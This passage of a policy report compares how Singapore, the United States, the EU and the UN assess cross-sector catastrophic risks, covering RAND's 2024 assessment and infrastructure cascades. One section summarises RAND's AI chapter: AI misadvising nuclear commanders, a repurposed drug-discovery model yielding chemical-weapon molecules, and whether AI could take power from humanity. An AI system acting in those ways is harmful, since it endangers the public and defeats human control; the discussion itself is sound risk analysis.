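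Scanners start with a question broad enough to allow surprises but narrow enough to exclude most irrelevant material. They then collect material from research journals, online forums, foreign-language sources and conversations with specialists. To find gaps, they can sort it under seven headings: social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal and ethical. A team that studies urban transport and has nothing under "legal" might check whether applications for licences to run self-driving vehicles are rising.

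The RAHS software platform extracted information from large amounts of data and displayed it so that analysts could look for patterns. Analysts still have to do much of the sorting because real warnings are rare. Suppose the software scans 100,000 reports in a month, ten of which are early signs of a real shock. If it flags nine of those ten and only 1% of the others, the analysts receive about 1,009 reports, of which nine matter.

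In the sense-making step, analysts ask whether a signal would surprise most people in their organisation, whether it appears in several unconnected places, and whether it could plausibly become important. They group related signals into larger forces and trace the consequences. One tool is a futures wheel, a diagram that shows an event's direct effects and then the effects that follow from those. The handbook also recommends the cross-impact matrix. Analysts from different agencies could use the modelling tools in RAHS together. RAHS also stored their discussions, so they could later check which assumption had failed.

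Senior officials then chose which issues deserved more work. In the version of this process that the Public Service Division described in 2011, they voted on each issue's impact, its likelihood and how badly it would catch agencies off guard. Officials had to judge their own blind spots to apply the third criterion, so the Centre kept watching some issues that had lost the vote.

The Centre shared its findings with agencies through publications, training workshops and joint projects. On the first working day of 2011, every government planning unit received a mock newspaper dated 2012. If an issue clearly belonged to one or more agencies, the Centre worked with them directly or set up a joint team.

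Chew told Brockmann that one of his biggest challenges was getting officials to commit to foresight, because many were too busy with immediate problems. In January 2012 his programme split its Horizon Scanning Centre into a Think Centre, which would write about emerging risks, and a Solutions Centre, which would train policymakers and help them use foresight methods. The existing Experimentation Centre continued to develop software and techniques. Chew said the split gave each centre a clearer role and made it easier to build up skills.

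### The connection to the budget

Since 1997 the government has required ministries to review their strategies against the national scenarios through a formal process called "Scenarios to Strategy". After 2003 the Scenario Planning Office, by then renamed the Strategic Policy Office, also set up interagency teams to follow up on issues that no ministry could handle alone. It worked with the finance ministry to combine strategic planning and budgeting in a single cycle. Each ministry receives a "block budget", a spending ceiling within which it sets its own priorities. According to the official history, the risk framework is also part of this cycle, so that the risks the framework identifies receive the resources they need.

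This is a more direct route from assessment to funding than the British or Dutch units have. A block budget does not by itself solve the problem of a safeguard that one ministry pays for and another benefits from, because the cost still comes out of the first ministry's ceiling unless the centre raises that ceiling or pays for the safeguard separately. The history gives no example of the centre doing either, and no figure for how much money has moved because of a scenario.

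### Whether a signal has changed a decision

The best-known test of the system concerns SARS. In *The Social Laboratory*, a Foreign Policy article on Singapore's use of mass surveillance and data analysis, Harris (2014) reports that Ho and his colleagues ran a simulation months after the epidemic to see whether they could have detected the outbreak from data. Ho called the results very encouraging but would not say what data they had used. Even if he is right, it's much easier to find signs of an outbreak when you already know it happened. A fair test would also count how many false alarms the same method would have raised in ordinary months.

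The official history says that Singapore would not have responded so aggressively to the H1N1 flu without its experience of SARS. It therefore credits a real crisis, rather than foresight, with changing how officials behaved.

Singapore's scenario planners were trying to convince others in government that terrorism was a likely threat when the September 2001 attacks took place, according to RSPRC, a research centre at National Taiwan University. Ho later argued in ETHOS's *Thinking About the Future* (2010) that decision-makers with plenty of information still ignore warnings because of groupthink, poor incentives and ministries that look only at their own part of a risk. If he is right, better scanning software would not have solved the main problem.

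RSPRC also argues that both futures feared in 1997 have come true. Its evidence is thin, and includes a former MP quoting a 30-year-old who compared Singapore to a six-star hotel. If the claim is correct, the planners were good at foresight but had little influence on policy.

Chew gave examples of projects with the housing and education ministries, but he didn't say what either ministry did differently afterwards. The Centre accepts that the impact of foresight "is not always immediate or measurable". It suggests looking for signs such as whether people share the work or want to collaborate, but these are closer to measures of popularity than of better decisions.

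None of these accounts identifies a decision that changed because of a signal found through horizon scanning. All the claims that the system works come from people who helped run it. A unit could collect better evidence quite cheaply by recording each warning, who received it and what they did, then asking an outside auditor to check a sample a few years later.

### The surveillance objection

RAHS grew partly out of an American surveillance project. After the attacks of 2001, John Poindexter, a former US national security adviser, developed Total Information Awareness, a plan to connect huge numbers of databases and search them for threats. Techdirt's *Singapore's Precarious Surveillance State The Envy Of US Intelligence Agencies* traces Singapore's system to a meeting between Ho and Poindexter in 2002. The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)* says that Poindexter's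 system never won approval in the United States, but that he advised on Singapore's. In its official history, the Singapore government names his project as an inspiration for large-scale searches.

Critics worry that a tool for spotting epidemics could also be used to watch citizens. Harris describes Singapore's privacy laws as virtually non-existent by American standards. He says the SARS simulation may have used private messages, financial data and medical records without consent or court approval. This is unconfirmed, but outsiders cannot rule it out because Ho kept the data secret.

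A cross-domain unit can do much of its work without personal data. Gas prices, harvests and shipping records would have been enough to follow the shock of 2022. Detecting a disease early is harder without it, because the first signs may be in patients' records. A government that copied the scanning process could limit it by law to public and commercial sources, and require separate permission to use data about individuals.

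### Possibilities without probabilities

Singapore's planners say they do not predict the future. The Centre for Strategic Futures bases this position on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where probabilities are known or measurable, and uncertainty, where they are not. According to its handbook, foresight helps when the patterns that prediction relies on break down. On this view, a precise probability for something unprecedented would only give false confidence.

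A government that cannot afford to prepare for every risk still has to choose which ones to prepare for, and its reasons are harder to examine if it leaves out how likely each risk is. The same objection applies to the British proposal to chart risks without their likelihood.

Singapore's officials voted on likelihood as well as impact, and under the handbook, teams are supposed to rank threats and opportunities by importance. But outsiders cannot check a ranking that has no published probabilities or dates. The 2011 list of emerging issues, for example, included an energy crisis and food price shocks. Both happened in 2022, but a long enough list of possible problems will always include some that come true.

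### What a larger country could copy

Singapore is a city-state with a very centralised government. Before he retired in 2010, Ho was head of the civil service and the top official for foreign affairs and for national security and intelligence coordination. The head of the civil service chaired the Centre's Strategic Futures Network, which brought together a deputy secretary from every ministry every two months. A prime minister's office would find it harder to make every ministry review its strategy against the same scenarios in a coalition government, where rival parties control different ministries.

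The network should be easier to copy, since Singapore took the idea from a similar one in Britain. Training and shared software do not depend on the state being small either. The budget link is the hardest part to transfer, because it needs a finance ministry willing to let another office influence spending.

Centralisation also limits who can challenge the scenarios. About 80 officials from more than 30 agencies worked on the 2016 edition, but RSPRC says that activists and non-governmental organisations have largely had no part in the process. The government no longer publishes the full scenarios, only some of the material behind them. Secrecy may let officials speak more freely, but it prevents outsiders from pointing out what the officials have missed. The official history says that planners who describe a radically different future may be seen as subversive, which gives them a reason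 to make their scenarios more palatable.

### The units in 2025 and 2026

The Centre for Strategic Futures has been part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office since July 2015. According to the Centre's *Who We Are* page, Charlene Han directs both the futures team and the team that runs strategic planning across government. The Strategy Group also influences how the government allocates resources, according to its recruitment page. Under this arrangement, foresight work can reach planners quickly, but the same person is responsible for both distant risks and this year's priorities.

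The Centre is small. Fourteen people signed its December 2025 greeting, which listed closer ties between foresight and strategy among the year's highlights (Centre for Strategic Futures, 2025). The Centre has since published its handbook and held a public event on a "K-shaped world".

The Centre does not mention RAHS in its current account of its history, and it is unclear whether the programme still runs in the form Chew described in 2013. But the methods have spread, and several ministries have their own foresight teams. The digital ministry produces a fortnightly digest of new signals.

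In 2025 the Civil Service College held an exercise about AI and used AI to run it. Staff wrote four deliberately far-fetched futures for training in the public service, then questioned chatbots that played the part of each one. The exercise helped participants notice their own assumptions about work and skills, but it was not designed to estimate how likely any of those futures was.

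## United States: a legal duty to assess global catastrophic risk

In December 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the government to assess global catastrophic risk. Unlike Singapore, which has permanent foresight staff in the Prime Minister's Office, the United States did not create a permanent unit to do this work and instead hired outside researchers to write the first assessment. A separate office in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) studies how failures spread through infrastructure. The Trump administration has proposed cutting most of that office's budget.

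### What the Act requires

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the department's disaster-response agency, responsible for the assessment. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires them to coordinate it with 16 listed groups of senior officials, from the national security adviser and the Treasury to NASA. The Act defines global catastrophic risk by the harm to human civilisation and sets no threshold for deaths.

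The Secretary had to report to four congressional committees by 23 December 2023, and must do so again every ten years. Each report has to include:

- expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately
- similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats, where these are "reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones
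- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why
- proposals for assessing these risks better in future

The Act also requires a strategy for looking after the population in a catastrophe, which officials must add as an annex to each federal interagency emergency plan. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are barely working, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. The failed services may include transport, communications, energy, health care and water.

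That is a kind of severe compound event that the British register does not score. Because planners start from the joint failure, they don't need to estimate how likely one failure makes another. But they can't use the assumptions to decide how much to spend on preparations.

FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the Secretary must send Congress a report on the exercise within another year. But the Act sets no deadline for adding the annex, and neither of these periods begins until it is added.

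The Act gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports. If the Treasury declined to estimate the financial effects of a pandemic, the Secretary could not order it to. The bill as first introduced would have created an interagency committee, co-chaired by a senior representative of the president and a deputy head of FEMA. Its members would have included the chair of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The final Act does not create a committee or list the Federal Reserve among the bodies to consult.

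### Which duties the government has met

DHS assigned the assessment to a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for it under contract. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline.

Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described the RAND report as DHS's own publication, but the RAND team wrote that its analyses would help inform FEMA's response to the Act and did not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion. It is unclear whether the Secretary also sent Congress an official report.

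RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is also narrower than the Act. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It treats these six as the threats the Act identified, but the Act gives them as examples, and lists "emerging technologies" where the assessment has AI and synthetic biology. A severe solar storm, which could damage electricity grids, appears only as an illustration of how to manage a risk. The researchers' task list also omits the estimate of cumulative 30-year risk. The Act allows for cases where estimating an individual threat is not feasible, but makes no such exception for the total.

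Less is known about the planning duties. Three months after the Act passed, FEMA issued the first edition of its *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), one of the plans that should have an annex. It is unclear whether FEMA has since written the annex or held the exercise.

### How RAND judged likelihood and consequence

Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on each hazard and asked the same questions about all six: what causes the risk, what harm it could do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk is changing, and what could reduce it. They could therefore publish the whole assessment, but it leaves out classified intelligence, which matters most for nuclear war.

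They measured harm in four ways: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, such as health or control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event could kill relatively few people and still bring society to a halt. Among other measures, they used a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Rhodes and Kemp's threshold of about 800 million deaths is 80 times as high, so a pandemic could easily count as a global catastrophe under one threshold but not the other.

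The table compares the six hazards. The 30-year column shows the assessment's figures converted to the period in the Act, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Hazard | Likelihood in the assessment | Chance in 30 years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% | Steady or falling |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% | Steady or falling |
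| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | From negligible to over 38% | Rising |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | – | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | More natural pandemics; little evidence on engineered ones | – | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | – | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

Willis and colleagues deliberately did not make probabilities their main result. They argued that the evidence for many of these risks is too limited, and the hazards too different, for a ranking by probability to be helpful. Geologists can date past eruptions, but the chance of a nuclear war depends on what a few leaders decide.

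They did conclude that overall risk had been increasing in recent years and would probably continue to increase over the coming decade. This is easier to defend than a precise total. The natural hazards are so unlikely that even removing the whole risk of a supervolcano, 0.2% over 30 years, would not offset a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of an equally harmful nuclear war. But the conclusion doesn't include the size of the increase, which a finance ministry would also want to know.

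The main chart plots the quality of the evidence against how far the harm would spread, rather than likelihood against impact. The report recommends developing plans where the evidence is adequate and funding research to reduce the uncertainty elsewhere. This keeps a government from building elaborate defences against a poorly understood danger. But it could also leave the least understood dangers without a plan for years, and a catastrophe could happen before the evidence is available.

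### AI's effect on the other hazards

Willis and colleagues name interactions between hazards as one of four factors behind the changes in risk. The others are technological change, weak international coordination, and failures of human development that make societies less stable. Yet their six assessments mainly cover direct effects, and they leave interactions to the final chapter. They also had low confidence in current knowledge of how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of a civilisation, a process that would probably involve many cascades.

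The chapter on AI goes furthest in tracing how one hazard affects others, because it treats AI mainly as something that worsens existing dangers. The researchers considered a faulty AI system launching a weapon the least likely way for AI to lead to nuclear war. They worried more that a system advising commanders would report an attack that wasn't happening, or that a government would start a war because it trusted AI to find all of its enemy's missiles.

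For pandemics, the chapter cites an experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery program's goal to reward toxicity, and the program designed molecules for chemical weapons. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nerve agents don't spread from person to person. The chapter acknowledges that someone would still have to make the molecules, which takes equipment and skill.

Its examples from infrastructure and finance are closer to the cascades described earlier. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of faulty new software. Similar failures at many firms that rely on AI could cause large losses before anyone could reverse the trades. An attacker could also send fake discount offers that lead customers to use more electricity at peak times, causing a blackout that affects hospitals. Willis and colleagues argue that whether such a disruption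 becomes a catastrophe depends more on how weak and interconnected the systems already are than on any revolutionary ability of the AI. If they are right, a unit could learn a lot about AI risk by studying power grids and payment systems.

Like the AI row of a cross-impact matrix, the chapter explains how AI could affect nuclear war, pandemics and the environment. But it gives no figure for how much more likely AI would make a catastrophe in each area, so readers can't tell which link deserves attention first.

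Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take power away from humanity within 30 years. They also reported surveys of AI researchers, in which the median probability given to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016 and 2022, and 2% in a similar survey in 2019. The surveys had no 30-year limit, so they don't contradict the team's finding. But when a danger has no precedent, a lack of evidence for it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, and they call the risk of AI deeply uncertain in the same chapter.

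The assessment also lists response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, on the grounds that the ways AI might cause harm are too uncertain. This seems mistaken, because a town without power needs water, food and medical care whatever caused the outage. The Act's planning assumptions would cover an AI-related blackout just as they would any other.

### National Critical Functions

The National Risk Management Center (NRMC), part of DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published a list of 55 National Critical Functions in 2019. These are services the country cannot do without, such as transmitting electricity, supplying water, providing medical care and settling payments. The list divides them into four groups: connect, distribute, manage and supply.

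Listing the functions that have to keep working, rather than the hazards that might disrupt them, can prevent departments from repeating the same analysis. Suppose a storm, a cyber attack and a faulty AI system could each black out a city. With a list of hazards, three departments might write separate entries, and each would have to work out how a blackout affects the water supply. With a list of functions, analysts study once how water depends on electricity and use the answer for all three hazards. Estimates of these dependencies could also be used in an input-output model.

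The list also applies to hazards nobody has thought of, because pumps need electricity whatever causes the outage. But it contains no likelihoods, so it can't help a government choose between preparing for storms and preparing for cyber attacks. It can also hide a common cause, such as a war that disrupts fuel, fertiliser and shipping together. Assessing every function against every other would take 2,970 judgements, so analysts still have to choose which pairs to study.

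The NRMC would be a natural place to connect the two approaches. For each of RAND's six hazards, its staff could identify the functions the hazard would disrupt first and trace the consequences. The Act does not assign that task to anyone.

### Cuts, a closed forecasting team and a new register

Since 2025 the NRMC has mostly had to defend its existing work. In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed cutting the NRMC by 35 positions and $70 million, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). TechTarget put the cut at $97.4 million, or 73% of the budget.

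The larger cut would have left the whole NRMC with about $36 million. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, one wing of the NRMC still had $64 million when the administration made its 2027 budget request, so the full cut had probably not taken effect. The new request would cut that wing's funding by more than half. It would also cut $18.5 million, most of the budget, from the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, which builds software for analysing risks across sectors.

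Two officials told Cybersecurity Dive that DHS had also reassigned the NRMC's leader, Mona Harrington, who had held the post since early 2022, to the service that guards federal buildings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that CISA was expected to shrink from about 3,700 employees to 2,600, with risk management among the areas losing the most staff. DHS said the restructuring would remove duplicated work. That may be true of some programmes, but it's hard to see who else in the government would simulate a failure across several sectors.

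Long-range forecasting in the intelligence agencies has also suffered. The National Intelligence Council had published its *Global Trends* reports since the late 1990s, and Willis and colleagues note that the 2021 edition was the first to discuss existential risk. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the reports. Her office accused the group of serving a political agenda in its draft of the next edition.

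In the meantime, President Trump had ordered a new assessment. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which he signed on 18 March, required the national security adviser to coordinate the development of a National Risk Register within 240 days, by 13 November. The register must "quantify" natural and malign risks to infrastructure and its users. The figures are to inform federal budget priorities, investment by states and companies, and the work of the intelligence agencies. Officials must review the register at least every four years.

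The register could be more useful than RAND's assessment because it would contain numbers and feed into budgets. However, the order does not ask for analysis of the links between risks. A strict reading of its phrase "natural and malign" would also exclude the Iberian blackout, which was neither a natural disaster nor an attack.

It is unclear whether the administration has finished the register. It could have done so without releasing a public version, since the order requires officials to publish a national resilience strategy but not the register.

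The same order criticised the government for organising preparedness through "overlapping and overbroad" lists of functions, including the National Critical Functions, and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes. Mondaq's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* warned that inclusion in or removal from such lists could affect companies in communications, transport, water and energy. Merging the lists could help a local official who now has to understand six of them. But if the government drops the National Critical Functions altogether, it will also lose a map of what depends on what.

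### A legal duty without a permanent unit

The Act has led to a public assessment of six extreme risks, with open discussion of how poor some of the evidence is. A department might never have produced this voluntarily. Another report is due by December 2033, whoever is president, unless Congress changes the law. A future president could, however, cancel the risk register by signing another order.

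Ten years is a long time between assessments, however, particularly for AI. The assessment discusses AI-enabled attacks on power grids and water plants. By May 2026, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had reported that CISA lacked money and leadership while AI's hacking abilities grew. The Act does not require anyone to revise the AI chapter in response.

A permanent unit would have staff whose job was to notice when departments' assumptions conflict. The research centre that RAND runs does separate tasks for DHS, each under its own agreement. DHS had hired RAND for a similar purpose in 2016, when it wanted a way to compare natural hazards and threats to the country (RAND, *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, 2018). Some of the expertise presumably stays at RAND between contracts, but a contractor cannot call the energy and health departments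 together when their assumptions conflict. None of the five main recommendations in the 2024 assessment is for a permanent unit, although the Act specifically calls for ways to improve the government's ongoing assessment of these risks.

A dedicated unit is not secure either. The NRMC had staff, a budget and its own simulation centre, and the administration still proposed to remove most of its money. The safest arrangement would probably be a law that names a small permanent staff and requires them to update the assessment every year or two. Congress could also set a deadline for the missing annex. An administration could still ignore the findings after both changes, but members of Congress would at least have a named official to question.

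### A review in the White House regulatory office

A proposed Catastrophic Risk Review would give the work to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of the White House budget office that already has authority over other agencies. Since the 1980s, presidents have required agencies to send OIRA their draft regulations, with an analysis of costs and benefits for the most important ones. OIRA asks other agencies to comment and can return a draft for more work.

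A review of catastrophic risks on the same model would have four steps:

1. Each agency identifies the catastrophic risks in its field, including any that its own policies increase.
2. It estimates how likely and how harmful they are, and lists measures that would reduce them.
3. It compares the costs and benefits of each measure.
4. OIRA checks the analysis, collects comments from other agencies and sends weak work back.

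The third step would help in the earlier example of an energy safeguard that mostly benefits the food sector, because cost-benefit analysis counts gains to everyone. In the fourth step, food officials could point out a link that energy officials had missed. But the energy ministry would still have to find the money. OIRA also usually reviews what agencies propose, and many catastrophic risks persist because no agency has proposed anything to address them.

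For rare disasters, analysts can sometimes work backwards from a measure's cost to the reduction in risk that would justify it. Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and the disaster would cost $50 trillion. The measure pays for itself if it reduces the annual chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 250,000. Experts who can't agree on the exact chance may still agree that the reduction is larger than that.

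The objection to using cost-benefit analysis here is that the worst outcomes can dominate the answer even though analysts know least about them. Suppose disasters that kill ten times as many people are only five times as rare:

| Deaths | How often | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Once in 100 years | 10,000 |
| 10 million | Once in 500 years | 20,000 |
| 100 million | Once in 2,500 years | 40,000 |
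| 1 billion | Once in 12,500 years | 80,000 |

More than half of the expected deaths come from the bottom row, for which there is no historical record. Counting only the rows up to 100 million deaths gives an average of 70,000 deaths a year, and including the last row raises it to 150,000. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett add, in a paper summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis*, that the harm might be infinite if extinction meant losing all future generations. Any measure that reduced the chance of such a loss even slightly would then be worth any price, and the analysis could no longer rank one such measure above another.

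This is a serious problem when deciding how much a country should spend in total, or how to divide money between pandemics and asteroids. It matters less when choosing between two measures against the same disaster. If both cost $100 million and one reduces the chance of the disaster twice as much, that one is the better buy however large the loss would be. Barrett has also used a related method to estimate the value of research into these risks, so that a government can pay to improve a poor estimate before relying on it.

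OIRA would still need the probabilities that RAND's researchers were reluctant to give. If officials ever complete the National Risk Register, they could use its figures for the infrastructure risks it covers. For other risks, OIRA could ask agencies to publish a range of probabilities and show whether the recommendation changes across that range. If it does change, the decision depends on a judgement about the probability, and the officials who approve the spending should know that beforehand.

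## European Union and United Nations: assessing risks across states

The European Union and the United Nations try to assess risks that cross borders as well as departments. They cannot return a weak analysis to a government, as the White House regulatory office can to an agency. They also depend on their member states for much of the evidence, and states may not want anyone to compare their weaknesses.

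### What states have to lose

Governments have reasons to withhold information about their risks. A list of a country's weakest substations would help a saboteur, and a frank official estimate of its debt problems could raise its borrowing costs. If an international body ranked countries by how long their hospitals could run without mains power, ministers from low-ranked countries would have to explain an embarrassing result at home, and high-ranked countries might have to lend generators. A government that hopes for aid has a reason to exaggerate its problems instead.

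EU law solves only part of this. Member states must send the European Commission, the EU's executive, a summary of their national risk assessments every three years, but EU treaties let them withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. National scales and scenarios also differ, as the Dutch and British ratings of a blackout did, so anyone merging 27 national assessments would face that problem many times.

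The risk to Europe depends partly on how likely disasters are to strike several countries at once, which can't be worked out by adding up national scores, even if every country uses the same scale. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance in any summer of wildfires too large for their own crews. If the fires are independent, five or more countries will need help in the same summer about once in 600 years. But suppose one summer in five is exceptionally hot across the continent, and each country's chance is 40% in those summers and 2.5% in the others. Each country's overall chance is still 10%, but five or more will need help in the same summer about once in 14 years. The EU keeps a shared reserve of firefighting aircraft, and the right size for it depends on how such common causes affect many countries at once.

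### The assessment promised in 2025

The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) said that the EU had no integrated assessment of risks, threats and their cascading effects. The first of its 30 actions was to produce one. The strategy built on a report by Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, who had called for a stronger EU role in preparing for crises.

The Commission is supposed to compile the assessment jointly with the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, with support from EU agencies. It should cover every sector and kind of hazard. The inputs include existing EU and national assessments, scientific research, early-warning systems, satellite data and information from businesses. Intelligence from member states is to come through one channel, the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, which combines the EU's civilian and military analysts.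 Using one channel should make governments more willing to share intelligence, because they know who will see it. However, analysts who write about food or energy may receive only a cautious summary.

The strategy doesn't explain how officials will combine all this. It sets no common scale, gives no rule for choosing scenarios and doesn't specify who decides when two sectors' assumptions conflict.

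Two other actions could help. The Commission promised a "crisis dashboard" to bring together different sectors' alert systems. It also said it would equip the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which organises disaster aid between European countries, to analyse cascading effects and build scenarios. The dashboard could show an official that a port has closed and that a medicine is running short, but the Centre's analysts would still have to work out whether one caused the other. A new crisis hub inside the Centre is meant to support the departments in charge "without taking over sectoral responsibilities". The British government made much the same compromise when it kept its lead departments.

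The assessment is meant to inform discussions among the commissioners, who can propose laws and spending. The Commission also promised to check how new policies affect preparedness, similar to the review of catastrophic risks proposed in Washington. This check could identify a farm policy that would make countries more dependent on imported fertiliser, but it would work much better if officials could look up that dependency in a finished assessment.

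### What the EU has published so far

The Commission planned to produce the assessment in 2026. It does not appear to have published a version by that December, and it is unclear whether officials have finished a confidential one. The strategy promised only to present the assessment, "when relevant", to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet.

Other parts of the strategy have moved faster. In November 2026 the Commission issued guidelines on helping people cope during the first 72 hours of a crisis and proposed an annual preparedness day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises*. It also recommended that national civil protection contact points test whether they could keep working during a disruption. Both the guidelines and the recommendation are non-binding. The advice is useful even without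 an assessment, because three days of food and water would have been more than enough for the Iberian blackout, whatever its cause. But it doesn't help governments decide what to do if a crisis lasts longer than three days.

In July, national ambassadors sent ministers a separate document, the Council of the European Union's *Common Understanding* (2026), which assesses the EU's strategic environment. CSDS (2026), a security research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, notes that this version is 20 pages long and public, though somewhat sanitised, whereas the EU released the 2021 version only as a four-page memo. The EU has become more open in this respect, but CSDS also recalls that many people in the EU did not take early assessments of the Russian threat seriously, and better data would not necessarily have changed that.

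The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has done work closer to what the strategy promised. Its researchers examined 47 risks, including cross-border risks and unlikely events with severe effects, according to PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*. They drew on scientific publications and reports from EU institutions. The JRC's presentation of the results, *Analysis of Risks Europe is facing*, has a chart that connects driving factors to risks and risks to the sectors they affect, and a causal-loop diagram of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

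The chart relies on the judgement of JRC experts, as a cross-impact matrix would. The chart could show that drought affects both energy and farming. To follow a cascade, an analyst would also need arrows from a damaged sector back to other risks, such as from a power shortage to a failure of the water supply. The diagram of the invasion suggests that the JRC can do this for a known crisis, but doing it for 47 risks that have not yet happened is a much larger job.

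### Too many links for experts to follow

Researchers ran into that problem when they tested a method for the European Environment Agency. *Systemic and Complex Risk Governance for Europe's Preparedness and Sustainability* (Durrant, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) studies how environmental risks spread through four systems: energy and industry, the economy and finance, food, and nature. The researchers first built a database of risks from published research. In workshops, experts then chose the most important drivers and combined them into "risk constellations", small groups of connected risks with a written account of how each leads to the next. The researchers also made a deck of risk cards for further workshops.

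The experts produced five such accounts. One describes how extreme weather, water stress and damaged ecosystems could slow the move to cleaner energy, and another describes how a working economy depends on water. In the accounts, harm repeatedly spread from one system to another through water, land, infrastructure and ecosystem services. A government that can't study every link could start with those four.

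Durrant and colleagues also found what they call a "complexity ceiling". Once risks had many connections, the experts could no longer keep an overview of the whole system. Singapore's officials had the same problem with their first map of national risks, and they dropped the less important risks. Using constellations instead keeps each group of risks small enough to discuss and leaves the others for another session. This preserves more detail, but it can miss links between constellations. The method also produces no probabilities, so the EU can't use it to work out how many firefighting aircraft to buy.

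### Twelve capabilities for 2040

Another JRC study avoids much of this difficulty by identifying what Europe should be able to do in any disaster. It was meant to guide EU spending on research into disaster resilience. In *A strategic foresight study identifying priority capabilities and emerging technologies towards 2040*, Tasoulas, Skiadaresis and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research and scanned for new developments, then used expert surveys, interviews and workshops to identify, check and rank the options. Combining survey results with discussion gives one persuasive participant less influence on the outcome than a workshop alone would.

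The process produced a list of 12 priority capabilities and another of 12 promising technologies. The Brussels Times reports that maintaining essential services came first. The capabilities also include early warning, cyber resilience, cross-border cooperation and helping citizens to act for themselves. Workshop participants stressed acting before a disaster over responding afterwards.

The top ranking of essential services is unsurprising, because early warning and cyber resilience are largely ways of keeping those services running. A budget official can learn little from a ranking that puts an aim above the means of achieving it. It would be more useful to compare, for example, spending a million euros on better flood sensors with spending the same amount on generators.

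The study also recommends "digital twins" of whole cities, which are computer models that closely track their real counterparts. A twin that showed how a flooded substation would affect phones and water could be very useful. But it would need data on how the networks connect, which the researchers who modelled British infrastructure could not get. Experts in the JRC study warned that technologies would probably fail if they could not work together or if people did not trust them.

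Planning by capability has the same weakness at European level as in the British proposal to drop likelihood. Cross-border cooperation helps when one country has wildfires, but how far countries can rely on it depends on how likely five of them are to need the same aircraft at once. The list of capabilities doesn't include an estimate of that likelihood.

### The argument for an EU planning capability

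*Not just an addendum*, a brief published in July 2026 by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU agency, argues that the main problem is the lack of planning for Europe as a whole. Governments have built shelters, set up alert systems and run exercises, but no European plan sets objectives, identifies resources and gives each country a target. The brief attributes this to a lack of common spending guidelines, the difficulty of measuring resilience, different views of the threat, and worries about national powers. Limited information-sharing and weak links between civilian and military planning make the problem worse.

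EUISS proposes a European resilience planning capability that would identify society's essential functions, assess the threats to them and guide countries in building what they lack. EU bodies, member states and outside partners would set the priorities together. Starting from functions would save analysts from repeating work, as the American list of National Critical Functions does.

Targets for each country would make the exercise more useful but harder to agree on. To decide that a country needs twice as many backup generators, planners have to know how many it has, and governments want to avoid that comparison. Different views of the threat also make agreement harder. A country that borders Russia may want to spend on shelters while one on the Mediterranean wants to spend on firefighting, and both may be right about their own risks.

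Political disagreement will probably limit such a body more than methodological problems will. Only eight member states currently want a stronger EU role in preparedness, according to the think tank BST Europe, and some worry that the Commission will exceed its powers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The EU's Preparedness Union* argues that the strategy is an attempt to scale up a concept designed for nation states, and that Brussels should define where it adds value.

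The wildfire example suggests one way to do that. National governments know more than the EU about their own forests and fire crews, but none of them can work out alone how often their neighbours will need help at the same time. An EU unit could leave states to assess their own forests and crews, and estimate how often requests for help will coincide. It would need only a few comparable figures from each country, which are easier to ask for than a full list of weak points. The EU already goes further in finance, where its European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the whole financial system.

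### The United Nations group of 2022

The UN has less power over its 193 member states than the EU has over its own, but in 2022 it quickly assessed a real cascade across borders. On 14 March, 18 days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Secretary-General António Guterres announced the Global Crisis Response Group on Food, Energy and Finance. His deputy, Amina Mohammed, chaired its steering committee, which brought together the heads of UN agencies, development banks and other international organisations. Rebeca Grynspan, the head of UNCTAD, coordinated the work. The group published its first brief on 13 April.

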